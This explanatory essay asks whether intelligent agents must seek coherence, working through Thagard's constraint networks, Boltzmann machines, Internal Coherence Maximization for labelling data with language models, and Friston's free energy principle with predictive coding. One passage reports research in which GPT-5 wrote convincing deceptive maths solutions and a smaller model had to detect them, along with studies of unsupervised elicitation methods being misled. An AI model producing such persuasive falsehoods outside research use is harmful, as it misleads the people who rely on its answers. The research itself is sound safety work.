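# Must Intelligent Agents Seek Coherence? The Arguments and the Free Energy Principle

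## Kinds of coherence and what it would mean for agents to need it

An agent is coherent when its beliefs, preferences and plans agree with one another. Writers in philosophy, economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have argued that an intelligent agent must have some such agreement, or at least keep working towards it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have proposed one of the most ambitious theories in this area, in which perception and action both reduce a single quantity, free energy. Free energy measures roughly how badly a system's model of the world fits what the system senses.

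Hardly anyone claims that an intelligent agent must bring all of its states into agreement. Decision theorists defend part of this claim, about preferences and bets, and philosophers of mind defend another part, about belief and intention. Friston's part is about the fit between a model and its observations, and he has not proposed that everything an agent believes and wants must agree.

### Agents and their states

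The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent very generally as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard theory, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, a person acts intentionally when the right mental states cause the movement in the right way. A belief represents the world as being a certain way (the fridge is in the kitchen). Beliefs can come in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 to 1. A preference ranks one outcome above another (soup over salad). A plan is a set of intentions to carry out a course of action (walk to the kitchen, then open the fridge). Davidson at first thought an intention was just a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. Most philosophers of action now side with Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as distinct mental states because of their role in long-term planning.

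Philosophers disagree about how much must go on inside a thing for it to have beliefs. Daniel Dennett thinks it is enough that we can predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states with the right content. Some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether their beliefs agree with one another.

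### Five kinds of incoherence

Coherence is always agreement by some standard, and the standards differ. The first four examples below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), with small changes.

- Logical incoherence: a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. His beliefs cannot all be true.
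- Probabilistic incoherence: a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.41 that it will not. The two add up to 1.01, and the rules of probability require exactly 1.
- Preference incoherence: a shopper prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples.
- Plan incoherence: someone intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike.
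- Explanatory incoherence: a man believes that heavy rain fell on his street all night and that the street was dry at dawn. Logic permits both (a tarpaulin might have covered the road), but the rain makes the dry street harder to account for.

Logical, probabilistic, preference and plan coherence usually require only that an agent's states do not conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* point out, explanatory coherence is richer because it involves one state positively supporting another. A belief about the capital of France and a belief about the protein in eggs are logically coherent, but neither helps explain the other.

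Whether one property underlies all these cases is an open question. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust examined three ways to explain what philosophers mean by "coherence" and found problems with each. So calling an agent "coherent" tells readers little unless the writer specifies the standard.

A coherent agent can also be badly wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's belief, goal and action agree perfectly, but it leaves the pizza in traffic. Coherence also doesn't determine which of several conflicting states an agent should give up. For example, Ali might believe that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. He could restore logical coherence equally well by giving up the first belief or by concluding that he can fly, and only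 evidence favours giving up the first belief.

### Being coherent and seeking coherence

Coherence is a condition an agent is in at a given time. An agent seeks coherence if it has a process or disposition that reduces disagreement among its states, even if it never eliminates that disagreement. A railway timetable without misprints is coherent, but it has no mechanism for correcting errors. A person who keeps learning may seek coherence all her life without attaining it, because new information keeps creating disagreements before she has resolved the earlier ones.

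Philosophers of rationality make a related distinction between requirements on states and requirements on processes, such as forming or dropping a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niko Kolodny argues that only requirements on processes can guide reasoning. His critics reply that reasons for belief also guide people, even though they are reasons for being in a state.

An agent can seek coherence in this sense without consciously aiming at it. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012), Friston recalls overturning a log at the age of eight and watching the woodlice underneath flee towards the dark. He decided that they moved faster, in random directions, when the sun warmed them, and were not purposefully seeking darkness. A mind might likewise become more coherent through a process that does not represent coherence. Ordinary human thinking often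 looks like this. Someone who wonders whether to believe a rumour thinks about the evidence for it, and rarely about whether believing it would make her more coherent.

### Coherence in one part and overall

The cook with the overcooked eggs has three beliefs that are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent. Each of the shopper's preferences is likewise unremarkable alone, and the fault is that together they form a cycle. An agent can therefore pass every local check and still lack overall coherence, which is coherence across all of its states at once.

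Overall coherence may not be worth having by every standard. In the preface paradox, an author sincerely asserts each claim in a book, then admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. These beliefs are logically inconsistent, yet they look reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. Credences that match these chances are probabilistically coherent, so the author can meet the standard of probability while failing that of logic. Gilbert Harman raised a different difficulty, which is that every belief has infinitely many trivial logical consequences, and nobody seems irrational for declining to clutter the mind with them.

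The same distinction divides writers on AI. The pseudonymous DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, argued that humans, animals and systems trained by deep learning do not behave like expected utility maximisers. Such an agent values every outcome on one fixed scale and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted value. A commenter replied that agents will tend to resolve their explicit incoherences, at least over what they currently care about, without needing to become utility maximisers globally. Both positions are conjectures, and DragonGod called the post low-confidence speculation. Still, the commenter's view is consistent, since an agent could seek coherence part by part and never reach it overall.

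### Surprise, divergence and free energy

Friston's theories start from a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce what an agent observes. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. An observation with probability 0.01 has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* uses blood pressure as an example. An animal survives only within a narrow range of pressures, and its pressure sensors implicitly "expect" readings in that range, so a reading outside it has high surprise.

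This quantity differs from the feeling of surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* distinguishes surprise as a negative logarithm from other notions of surprise, using the example of a television screen full of static. Each frame is one of a vast number of equally likely patterns, so its surprise in the technical sense is very high, yet the viewer soon gets bored.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Suppose a coin is fair but an observer believes it lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. This is the observer's average extra surprise per toss from holding the wrong belief. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on which distribution is used to approximate the other. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time and the observer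 believed it was fair, the divergence would be about 0.37 nats. Because KL divergence comes in degrees, it suits an account of agents that reduce a mismatch without eliminating it.

This literature uses "free energy" to refer to three different things. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, equal to the surprise plus the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the exact answer given by probability theory. Expected free energy scores a possible course of action by how far its likely outcomes are from the preferred ones and how much information the agent expects to gain. The free energy principle is the wider claim that any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising variational free energy. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by minimising free energy.

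Variational free energy is different from the free energy of physics, which is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains that the name carried over mainly because both formulas combine an energy term with an entropy term.

Friston came to these ideas from brain imaging. He invented statistical parametric mapping, a widely used method for analysing brain scans. *SPM—30 years and beyond* traces this and his other methods to research on schizophrenia and to theoretical work on how brains learn what is valuable. In London during the 1990s he met Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped design the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that infers the causes of its inputs by minimising variational free energy. Friston says he sent Hinton some notes on how living things might do the same, never heard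 back, and published them about four years later as the free energy principle. According to Gottwald and Braun, the idea began as an interpretation of how the cortex responds to stimuli and gradually became a general theory of intelligent agency.

### Four senses of "necessary"

Saying that agents need coherence can mean that a thoroughly incoherent agent is impossible, loses out, is rare, or disintegrates. Different groups of writers defend each of these claims, and an argument for one does not establish another.

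According to one claim from the philosophy of mind and action, coherence might be part of what it is to be an agent. In *Fitting Things Together* (reviewed in Way 2022), the philosopher Alex Worsnip proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent just when it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who holds them is disposed to revise at least one on becoming conscious of them all at once. If the would-be shopper sees clearly that she must cycle now in order to shop, does not intend to cycle, and feels no pull to change anything, then arguably she does not intend to shop. On Worsnip's proposal, agents necessarily tend to seek coherence, but people can still have a great many incoherent attitudes if they never notice the incoherence.

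Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, also build coherence into agency in *Active Inference* (2026). They count a system as an agent if its actions are intentional, explainable and rational, where "rational" means normatively coherent and following from a model of the world. They argue that an agent designed using active inference meets this condition automatically, because any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model, never from the way it chooses. Coherence in this sense is a relation between an agent's actions and whatever beliefs and preferences it has.

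Decision theorists and economists argue instead that an agent needs coherence to avoid loss. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.41 should regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 41p as a fair price for one that pays £1 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends £1.01 and collects £1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The counterpart for preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable individually but that leave it with less than it could have kept. On this view, an agent can be incoherent, and incoherence harms it only if it meets someone able and willing to exploit it.

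Evolution, competition or training might also favour coherent agents. Levine suggests that competition may over time select for agents that behave as if they were maximising some objective, even if nobody designed them to, because an agent with cyclical preferences will pay to trade its way around the cycle. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, explicitly encodes an objective by scoring actions with a numerical reward, although a trained agent often fails to adopt that reward as its own goal. The strength of this pressure depends on the environment, and DragonGod asked for the missing evidence on which environments select for coherence and how much of it they produce.

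The broadest claim comes from physics. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, all biological systems keep themselves intact by minimising variational free energy, which holds their sensory and physiological states within a small, familiar range. Friston has extended the claim to any self-organising system. If the argument works, it applies to bacteria as well as people, so it cannot by itself explain why intelligent agents in particular would need coherent beliefs or plans. *Answering Schrödinger's question* also appeals to evolutionary history, attributing the tendency to avoid surprise to natural selection, since systems that could hold themselves together outlasted those that could not.

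## How a system can search for a coherent set of beliefs

Ali, who believed he was Superman but could not fly, had only three beliefs to reconcile. Most people have thousands, and giving up one to settle a conflict can create another. A system that seeks coherence therefore needs a way to compare whole sets of beliefs, and a way to find a good set without examining every possibility. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines exactly how to compare sets and tries out five methods for finding a good one.

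### Scoring a set of beliefs

Their account starts with elements, which can be propositions, goals, actions or even parts of an image. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and a negative constraint links two that resist fitting together. Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength. The task is to split the elements into an accepted set and a rejected set. A split satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. The score W is the total weight of the satisfied constraints, and the most coherent split is the one with the highest W.

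The constraints depend on the kind of coherence. For explanatory coherence, they come from Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* (1989), in which a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and incoheres with hypotheses that contradict it or compete to explain the same evidence. For plans, a positive constraint links an action to a goal it helps achieve, and a negative constraint links actions that nobody can combine, such as being in Paris and being in London at the same time.

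Each constraint holds between only two elements, so none can represent a conflict like that of the cook with the overcooked eggs, whose three beliefs clashed only when taken together. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this limitation and add that constraints on three or more elements are very difficult to compute with.

### The wet street

Suppose someone looks out in the morning and sees a wet street (E). Perhaps it rained overnight (R), or perhaps a cleaning lorry washed the street (S). The forecast was for a dry night, and D is the proposition that the forecast was right. E always stays in the accepted set, and the constraints are:

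- E and R fit together, with weight 3, because rain would explain the wet street.
- E and S fit together, with weight 1, because washing would explain it less well.
- R and S compete to explain the same thing, with weight 2.
- R and D conflict, with weight 2.
- Accepting D earns 1 by itself, because forecasts deserve some trust.

There are eight possible splits.

| Accepted along with E | Weights satisfied | W |
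|---|---|---|
| R | 3 + 2 + 2 | 7 |
| R and S | 3 + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| R and D | 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 |
| S and D | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 6 |
| R, S and D | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| S | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 0 | 0 |

Accepting only the rain scores 7 out of a possible 9. No split reaches 9 because the constraints pull against one another.

Someone might believe that a lorry washed the street and that the forecast was right. This set scores 6. Adding the belief that it rained lowers the score to 5, and dropping either of the original beliefs lowers it to 3. Because changing any one belief lowers the score, a search that changes one belief at a time and accepts only improvements gets stuck. Reaching the best set requires changing all three beliefs.

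One of the five methods is a search of this kind. It begins with a random split and repeatedly moves whichever element raises W the most, breaking ties at random. In the wet street example, it fails 7 times in 24, ending up at the lorry and the forecast. Repeating the search helps a good deal, since three independent attempts would all fail only about 2.5% of the time.

In a simpler method, the system decides on the elements one at a time and never revises a decision. If it considers the rain first, it accepts R and then rejects S and D, which is the best answer. If it considers the lorry and the forecast first, it accepts both, and rejecting the rain then satisfies more weight (4) than accepting it (3). The system's beliefs therefore depend on the order in which it considers the elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend this method, but they suspect that it partly describes people,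 who have limited attention and memory.

Thagard and Verbeurgt prefer a neural network. Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1, positive constraints become excitatory links, and negative constraints become inhibitory links. All the units start near zero and update together until they stop changing, and the network accepts every element whose unit ends above zero. With the street's weights divided by ten, E fixed at 1 and their usual update rule, the rain's activation rises to 0.30 at the first update. The lorry and the forecast both rise slowly to about 0.14, then fall below zero at the seventh update as the rain inhibits them. The rain settles near 0.9 and the other two near −0.6. No belief comes first in this process, which Thagard and Verbeurgt use to answer the old objection that justifying beliefs by coherence is circular.

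### Coherence as low energy

The neural network is related to models that physicists developed for magnetic materials. In a Hopfield network, each unit takes one of two values, and symmetrical links between units favour either matching or differing values. The better the values fit the links, the lower the network's energy. If accepted elements count as +1 and rejected ones as −1, the energy of a street split is 9 − 2W, where 9 is the total weight of all the constraints. The most coherent split therefore has the lowest energy. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that such a network always settles if its units update one at a time, but it may reach only a local optimum. A Hopfield network that started with the lorry and the forecast would stay there.

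The Boltzmann machine, developed by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, escapes bad solutions by adding chance. Its units usually move to lower the energy but sometimes raise it, and a "temperature" sets how often. If the energy is −W, which ranks the splits in the same order, then at a temperature of 1 the stuck network accepts the rain with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, each time that unit's turn comes. From there it can drop the lorry and then the forecast, improving the score each time. Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature, so that the system can leave bad solutions, and lowers it slowly so that the system settles in a good one.

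If the temperature stays at 1, the machine keeps moving between splits, and in the long run it visits each one with a probability proportional to exp(W). For the best split, exp(7) is about 1,097, and the sum over all eight splits is about 2,497, so the best split has a probability of about 0.44. The three splits that score 6 have a probability of about 0.16 each, or 0.48 together. At any given moment, the machine is therefore more likely than not to be in a split that is less coherent than the best one.

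Spreading probability over the eight splits in proportion to exp(W) minimises a free energy, which is the average energy minus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability is. Putting all the probability on the best split gives an energy of −7 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −7. Spreading it in proportion to exp(W) raises the average energy to −6.33 but gives an entropy of 1.49, for a total of −7.82. Friston's variational free energy has the same form. A system that minimises energy minus entropy therefore spreads its probability over fairly coherent sets instead of committing to the most coherent one.

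Hedging may be wiser than committing to one split. The probabilities of the four splits that include rain add up to 0.82, which seems a sensible degree of confidence in rain for someone who has only looked out of the window. But this calculation treats the weights as logarithms of probabilities, and Thagard and Verbeurgt do not claim that they are. To commit to the best split, the system has to lower its temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, that split's probability rises to about 0.95.

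### The cost of finding the best set

Checking every split is easy for three open questions. For 100 elements there are 2^100 splits, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made the same point about logical coherence in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), which argues for a standard of rationality that real believers could meet. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is logically consistent is to write out a truth table, with one line for each combination of true and false. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in 20 billion years, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs, which has about 3.5 × 10^41 lines.

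A cleverer method than a truth table might skip nearly all of those lines. But Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof that finding the most coherent split is NP-hard applies to every method. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in that class. The proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. A coherence problem with only negative constraints is exactly this problem. So a polynomial-time method for coherence could be used to solve MAX CUT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

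Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, meaning that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the usual reasons for this belief. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for the hardest NP problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all NP problems.

Thagard and Verbeurgt also presumed that the time needed would grow exponentially with the number of beliefs, but NP-hardness doesn't imply that. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a logic problem among the hardest in NP, takes exponential time to solve, but the AI company OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster method. That method still takes far more than polynomial time, and as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it doesn't speed up some other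 NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Unless P equals NP, the time needed to find a perfectly coherent set of beliefs grows faster than any polynomial, but how fast it must grow is unknown.

An approximate solution takes much less computation to find. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method for MAX CUT that achieves on average at least 87.8% of the best possible weight, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the same guarantee carries over to coherence. The guarantee applies only to W, so a solution can score close to the maximum and still accept the wrong beliefs. In the wet street example, the lorry and the forecast score 6 out of the best possible 7, or about 86%, but get all three open questions wrong.

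Their neural networks have no such guarantee but have done well in practice. ECHO, Thagard's program for explanatory coherence, settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updating on more than a dozen cases from the history of science and the law, some with over 150 propositions. A related program compared *West Side Story* with 25 of Shakespeare's plays and picked out *Romeo and Juliet*. On the examples Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, the neural network, the step-by-step search and the method with the guarantee agreed except on ties. Researchers set up these small problems by hand, so the results are weak evidence about a mind with millions of beliefs.

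In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright objected to using the model to explain how people reason. The model assumes that people make reasonable inferences by computing the most coherent split. If a brain uses a shortcut that sometimes misses that split, it is computing something else, and the theory still needs an account of what that is. This is less of a problem for the claim that agents seek coherence, because a process can reliably raise W without ever finding its maximum.

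### Internal Coherence Maximization

Thagard's programs need someone to write down the constraints. A language model pretrained to predict a huge amount of text can supply many of them itself, because it can estimate how likely one answer is given others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses these estimates to label data without human answers.

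Suppose the data are 2,560 worked solutions to school maths problems, and each needs the label True or False. ICM scores a complete set of labels as follows:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To find the mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, asks the model for the probability of that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness. A contradiction is, for example, a pair of different answers to the same problem that both have the label True. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two parts. The search then goes like this:

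1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the clashing pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down, keep the change only sometimes, and less often for bigger drops and later in the search.
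5. Go back to step 2, sometimes revisiting examples that already have a label.

Step 4 is simulated annealing again. It took between two and four rounds per example, on average, to label a small set of 128.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models (open models from Meta) on the labels the models had produced and compared them with models trained on other labels. The figures are the percentages of new examples the models answered correctly.

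| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except for the helpfulness task, where they are human judgements. People scored only 60% on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the runs on files with the true labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They also randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's, perhaps because ICM's mistakes, unlike random ones, fit the model's concept of the task.

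They also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, an assistant trained with ICM's labels matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, where the human labels were probably better.

In one test, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. ICM could also get stuck in a poor solution, like the believer in the lorry. This often happened when it started with every example labelled, either at random or with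 the model's first guesses. Starting with a few labels did much less harm, even if all of them were wrong, because the search could correct them.

### Why mutual predictability can track the truth

ICM's labels are often correct, even though it receives no correct answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the pretrained model already contained the information needed to produce them. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set.

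In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their chips. The rest never use mayonnaise. They have either mustard or something else on their burgers and either ketchup or something else on their chips, and each of the four combinations accounts for 17.5% of people. Taken separately, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it is the most coherent pair of answers. It also takes the fewest bits to describe, so a search for coherence is in this sense a search for the pattern that compresses best, given the information already in the model.

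Their search method resamples one answer at a time, given all the others, much as a Boltzmann machine updates its units. It converges to a distribution in which the probability of each set of answers is proportional to 2 raised to the power of β times the set's coherence, where β is the inverse of a temperature. At β = 1, these probabilities match those of the system's model, and at high β the system almost always chooses the most coherent sets. ICM is closely related but not an exact case, because it predicts each label from all the others, whereas their definition of coherence adds the answers one after another.

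Qiu and colleagues studied learners that use coherence to avoid overfitting labelled examples. They proved that a lower bound on such a learner's worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that produced the data. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available. They warn that a worst-case bound may be a poor guide to typical cases, and they have not directly compared coherence with rival methods. The theorem covers learners that still have some correct labels to fit, and they conjecture that seeking coherence alone is equivalent.

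The experiments are small but encouraging. A model with about a billion parameters began with 25% accuracy on sets of 100 maths problems and reached 36% after 40 rounds of search, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy at each run's best round averaged 46%, though picking the best round overstates the method's performance. On problems outside the search, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

### Coherent but false

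The delivery drone with the mislabelled map was coherent but wrong, and an old objection to coherence theories is that any coherent set of beliefs might be wrong too. The wet street example shows how easily this can happen if we drop the rule that E, the wet street, must be accepted. The best split then rejects both E and R, the rain, and accepts the lorry and the forecast. This satisfies the link between E and R, because both are rejected, as well as both of the rain's conflicts, and it earns the forecast's bonus. It scores 8, compared with 7 for believing in rain, so the most coherent opinion is that the street is dry, even if it looks wet from the window.

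Something similar can happen in language models. Before ICM, a leading method looked for knowledge inside a model by searching for a feature whose values for a statement and its negation are consistent, as truth values are. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can also pass this test, and in experiments such methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested later prompting and probing methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and found that prominent features unrelated to truth misled all of them. Combining several methods helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem.

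Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that a sensible search favors some elements over others. Thagard's theory gives priority to the results of observation and experiment, though it can still reject a result that clashes badly with everything else. If accepting E earns a bonus instead of being compulsory, any bonus above 1 makes the rain win again. Since the world partly causes observations, beliefs that cohere with them have some chance of matching the world. But coherence cannot set the size of the bonus, which has to reflect how reliable the observer's eyes are.

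For language models, Qiu and colleagues use the pretrained model in place of observations. They argue that it has learned from so much text that most coherent falsehoods conflict with something it has learned. In one experiment, they had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, then incorrect but convincing ones. A far smaller model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately. But the deceptive solutions supported one another less than the honest ones did, so they could still be identified. GPT-5 wrote these falsehoods on request, so the result may not carry over to mistakes that a model makes unintentionally.

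Anchoring also mattered in Qiu and colleagues' own search. When each new answer depended only on the current set of answers, some runs collapsed, and the researchers suspect that those runs had drifted towards answers that were coherent but wrong. Drawing half of the probability from the model's starting state made the runs steadier. But the starting state depends on the text that produced it, so a falsehood repeated in most of that text would get the same priority as a fact.

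## How minimising variational free energy fits beliefs to evidence

In the constraint networks, the wet street counted as a fact only if someone gave that observation a large enough bonus, and coherence did not determine how large the bonus should be. In Friston's theories, the generative model determines how much weight an observation gets. An observer with poor eyesight, for example, needs a model in which dry streets often look wet. Minimising variational free energy then adjusts the observer's belief about the causes to fit both the model and the observation.

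### Scoring a belief about rain

Let o be an observation, s its hidden cause, p the generative model and q the observer's current belief about the cause. The exact posterior, p(s|o), is the belief that Bayes' rule recommends once the observation is in. Variational free energy is

F = KL(q ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which stays the same whatever the observer believes about the cause. Only the divergence depends on q, so F is lowest when q is the exact posterior.

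Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 0.3 that it rained overnight. In her model, the street is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not. The probability of a wet street is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so seeing one has a surprise of 0.892 nats. Bayes' rule raises her credence in rain to 0.27/0.41, or 0.659. If she keeps her credence at 0.3, its divergence from this posterior is 0.267 and F is 1.158. Raising it to 0.659 removes the divergence and reduces F to 0.892.

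According to Bayes' rule, the posterior equals p(s) × p(o|s) / p(o). If we substitute this into the formula, the two ln p(o) terms cancel and leave

F = KL(q ‖ p(s)) − (the average of ln p(o|s) under q)

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) calls the first part complexity and the second accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, so minimising it favours small changes in belief. Accuracy is high when the observation is likely given the causes the observer believes in.

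| Credence in rain | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | −1.609 | 1.966 |
| 0.3 (the prior) | 0 | −1.158 | 1.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | −0.857 | 0.945 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0.273 | −0.619 | 0.892 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | −0.256 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 1.204 | −0.105 | 1.309 |

Being certain of rain gives the best accuracy, but one look out of the window doesn't justify that much confidence, and certainty has a higher F than ignoring the wet street.

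### Computing F without the exact posterior

Bayes' rule requires p(o), which is a sum over every possible combination of causes. The sum has two terms in the rain example, but the number doubles with each additional yes-or-no cause. As Levine explains, computing F avoids this sum, because complexity and accuracy require only the prior, the likelihoods and an average under q. A system can estimate that average by drawing samples from q. The estimate doesn't show how much of F is surprise and how much is divergence. But surprise stays constant as the belief q changes, so any change to q that lowers F also brings q closer to the exact posterior.

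Searching through all possible beliefs would still take too much computation, so practical methods search a simpler family, which can distort the answer. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of two equally likely causes, rain or a cleaning lorry, made the street wet. The exact posterior gives each a probability of 0.5 and rules out both together. But suppose her system can store only a separate credence for each cause and must treat the two as independent. If it sets both credences to 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.25 to the impossible combination of rain and a lorry, which makes F infinite. F is lowest when one credence is 1 and the other is 0. It is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above the surprise, and the choice between the causes is arbitrary.

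Even the exact posterior is correct only under the observer's model. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) points out that minimising F does not by itself make the model appropriate to the environment. If the model is wrong in ways that matter, F stays high, and active inference needs ways to revise the model. For example, suppose the street is often wet on dry mornings because a lorry washes it. If the observer learns this and raises the probability of a wet street without rain from 0.2 to 0.6, the surprise of a wet street falls from 0.892 to 0.371 nats, and the posterior for rain falls to 0.39.

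### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how a brain could reduce F through many small, local adjustments. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version in 1999, and Friston developed the idea in the 2000s. If all the noise follows bell curves, the part of F that depends on the brain's estimate is a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance).

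Suppose someone expects a bath to be 36°C, with a variance of 4, and the temperature sensors in her hand signal 40°C, with a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 for the expectation and 1 for the sensors. The process goes like this:

1. The current estimate, 36, goes down to the sensory level as a prediction.
2. The sensory level subtracts the prediction from the signal, and the error of 4 goes back up.
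3. Multiplying the error by its precision gives an upward pull of 4 × 1 = 4. The expectation pulls the other way, in proportion to how far the estimate has moved from 36, but so far this pull is zero.
4. The estimate moves by a fraction of the net pull. If the fraction is 0.4, it moves to 37.6.
5. The new estimate goes down as the next prediction, and the cycle repeats.

The estimate moves to 37.6, 38.4 and 38.8, then settles at 39.2, where the pulls of the expectation and the sensors balance. Half the weighted sum of squared errors, which is the part of F that changes, falls from 8 to 3.2, 2.0, 1.7 and finally 1.6. It never reaches zero because the expectation and the sensors still disagree, so minimising F increases coherence, by the standard of probability, without making it complete.

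If the bather wears thick gloves, the variance of the sensory signal might rise to 16, which lowers its precision to 0.0625. The same signal then moves the estimate only to 36.8.

Surprise includes a penalty that grows with the variance a system assigns to its sensors, so the system can't keep lowering surprise by treating its senses as unreliable and dismissing every error. For this one reading, surprise is lowest at a sensor variance of 12 and rises at any higher variance.

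The proposed brain circuits have many levels. The expectation of 36°C might be a prediction from a higher level, which estimates how hot this household likes its baths. An unexpectedly hot bath would also revise that estimate a little. Each level exchanges signals only with the levels next to it, so no part of the system needs to have access to all the beliefs at once.

### Agreement between neighbouring beliefs

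Belief propagation coordinates many beliefs in a similarly local way. Each belief covers a small group of variables, and groups that share a variable exchange messages about it. A message contains one number for each value of the shared variable, summarising how well that value fits with everything on the sending side. To calculate a group's outgoing message, the algorithm multiplies the group's own probabilities by the messages from its other neighbours, then sums over the variables that the receiver does not share.

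Gottwald and Braun explain that belief propagation is equivalent to variational inference with an approximation called the Bethe free energy, which adds up contributions from small groups of variables instead of scoring one distribution over all of them. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) describes minimising the Bethe free energy under a consistency constraint, which requires neighbouring beliefs to give the same probabilities to the variables they share.

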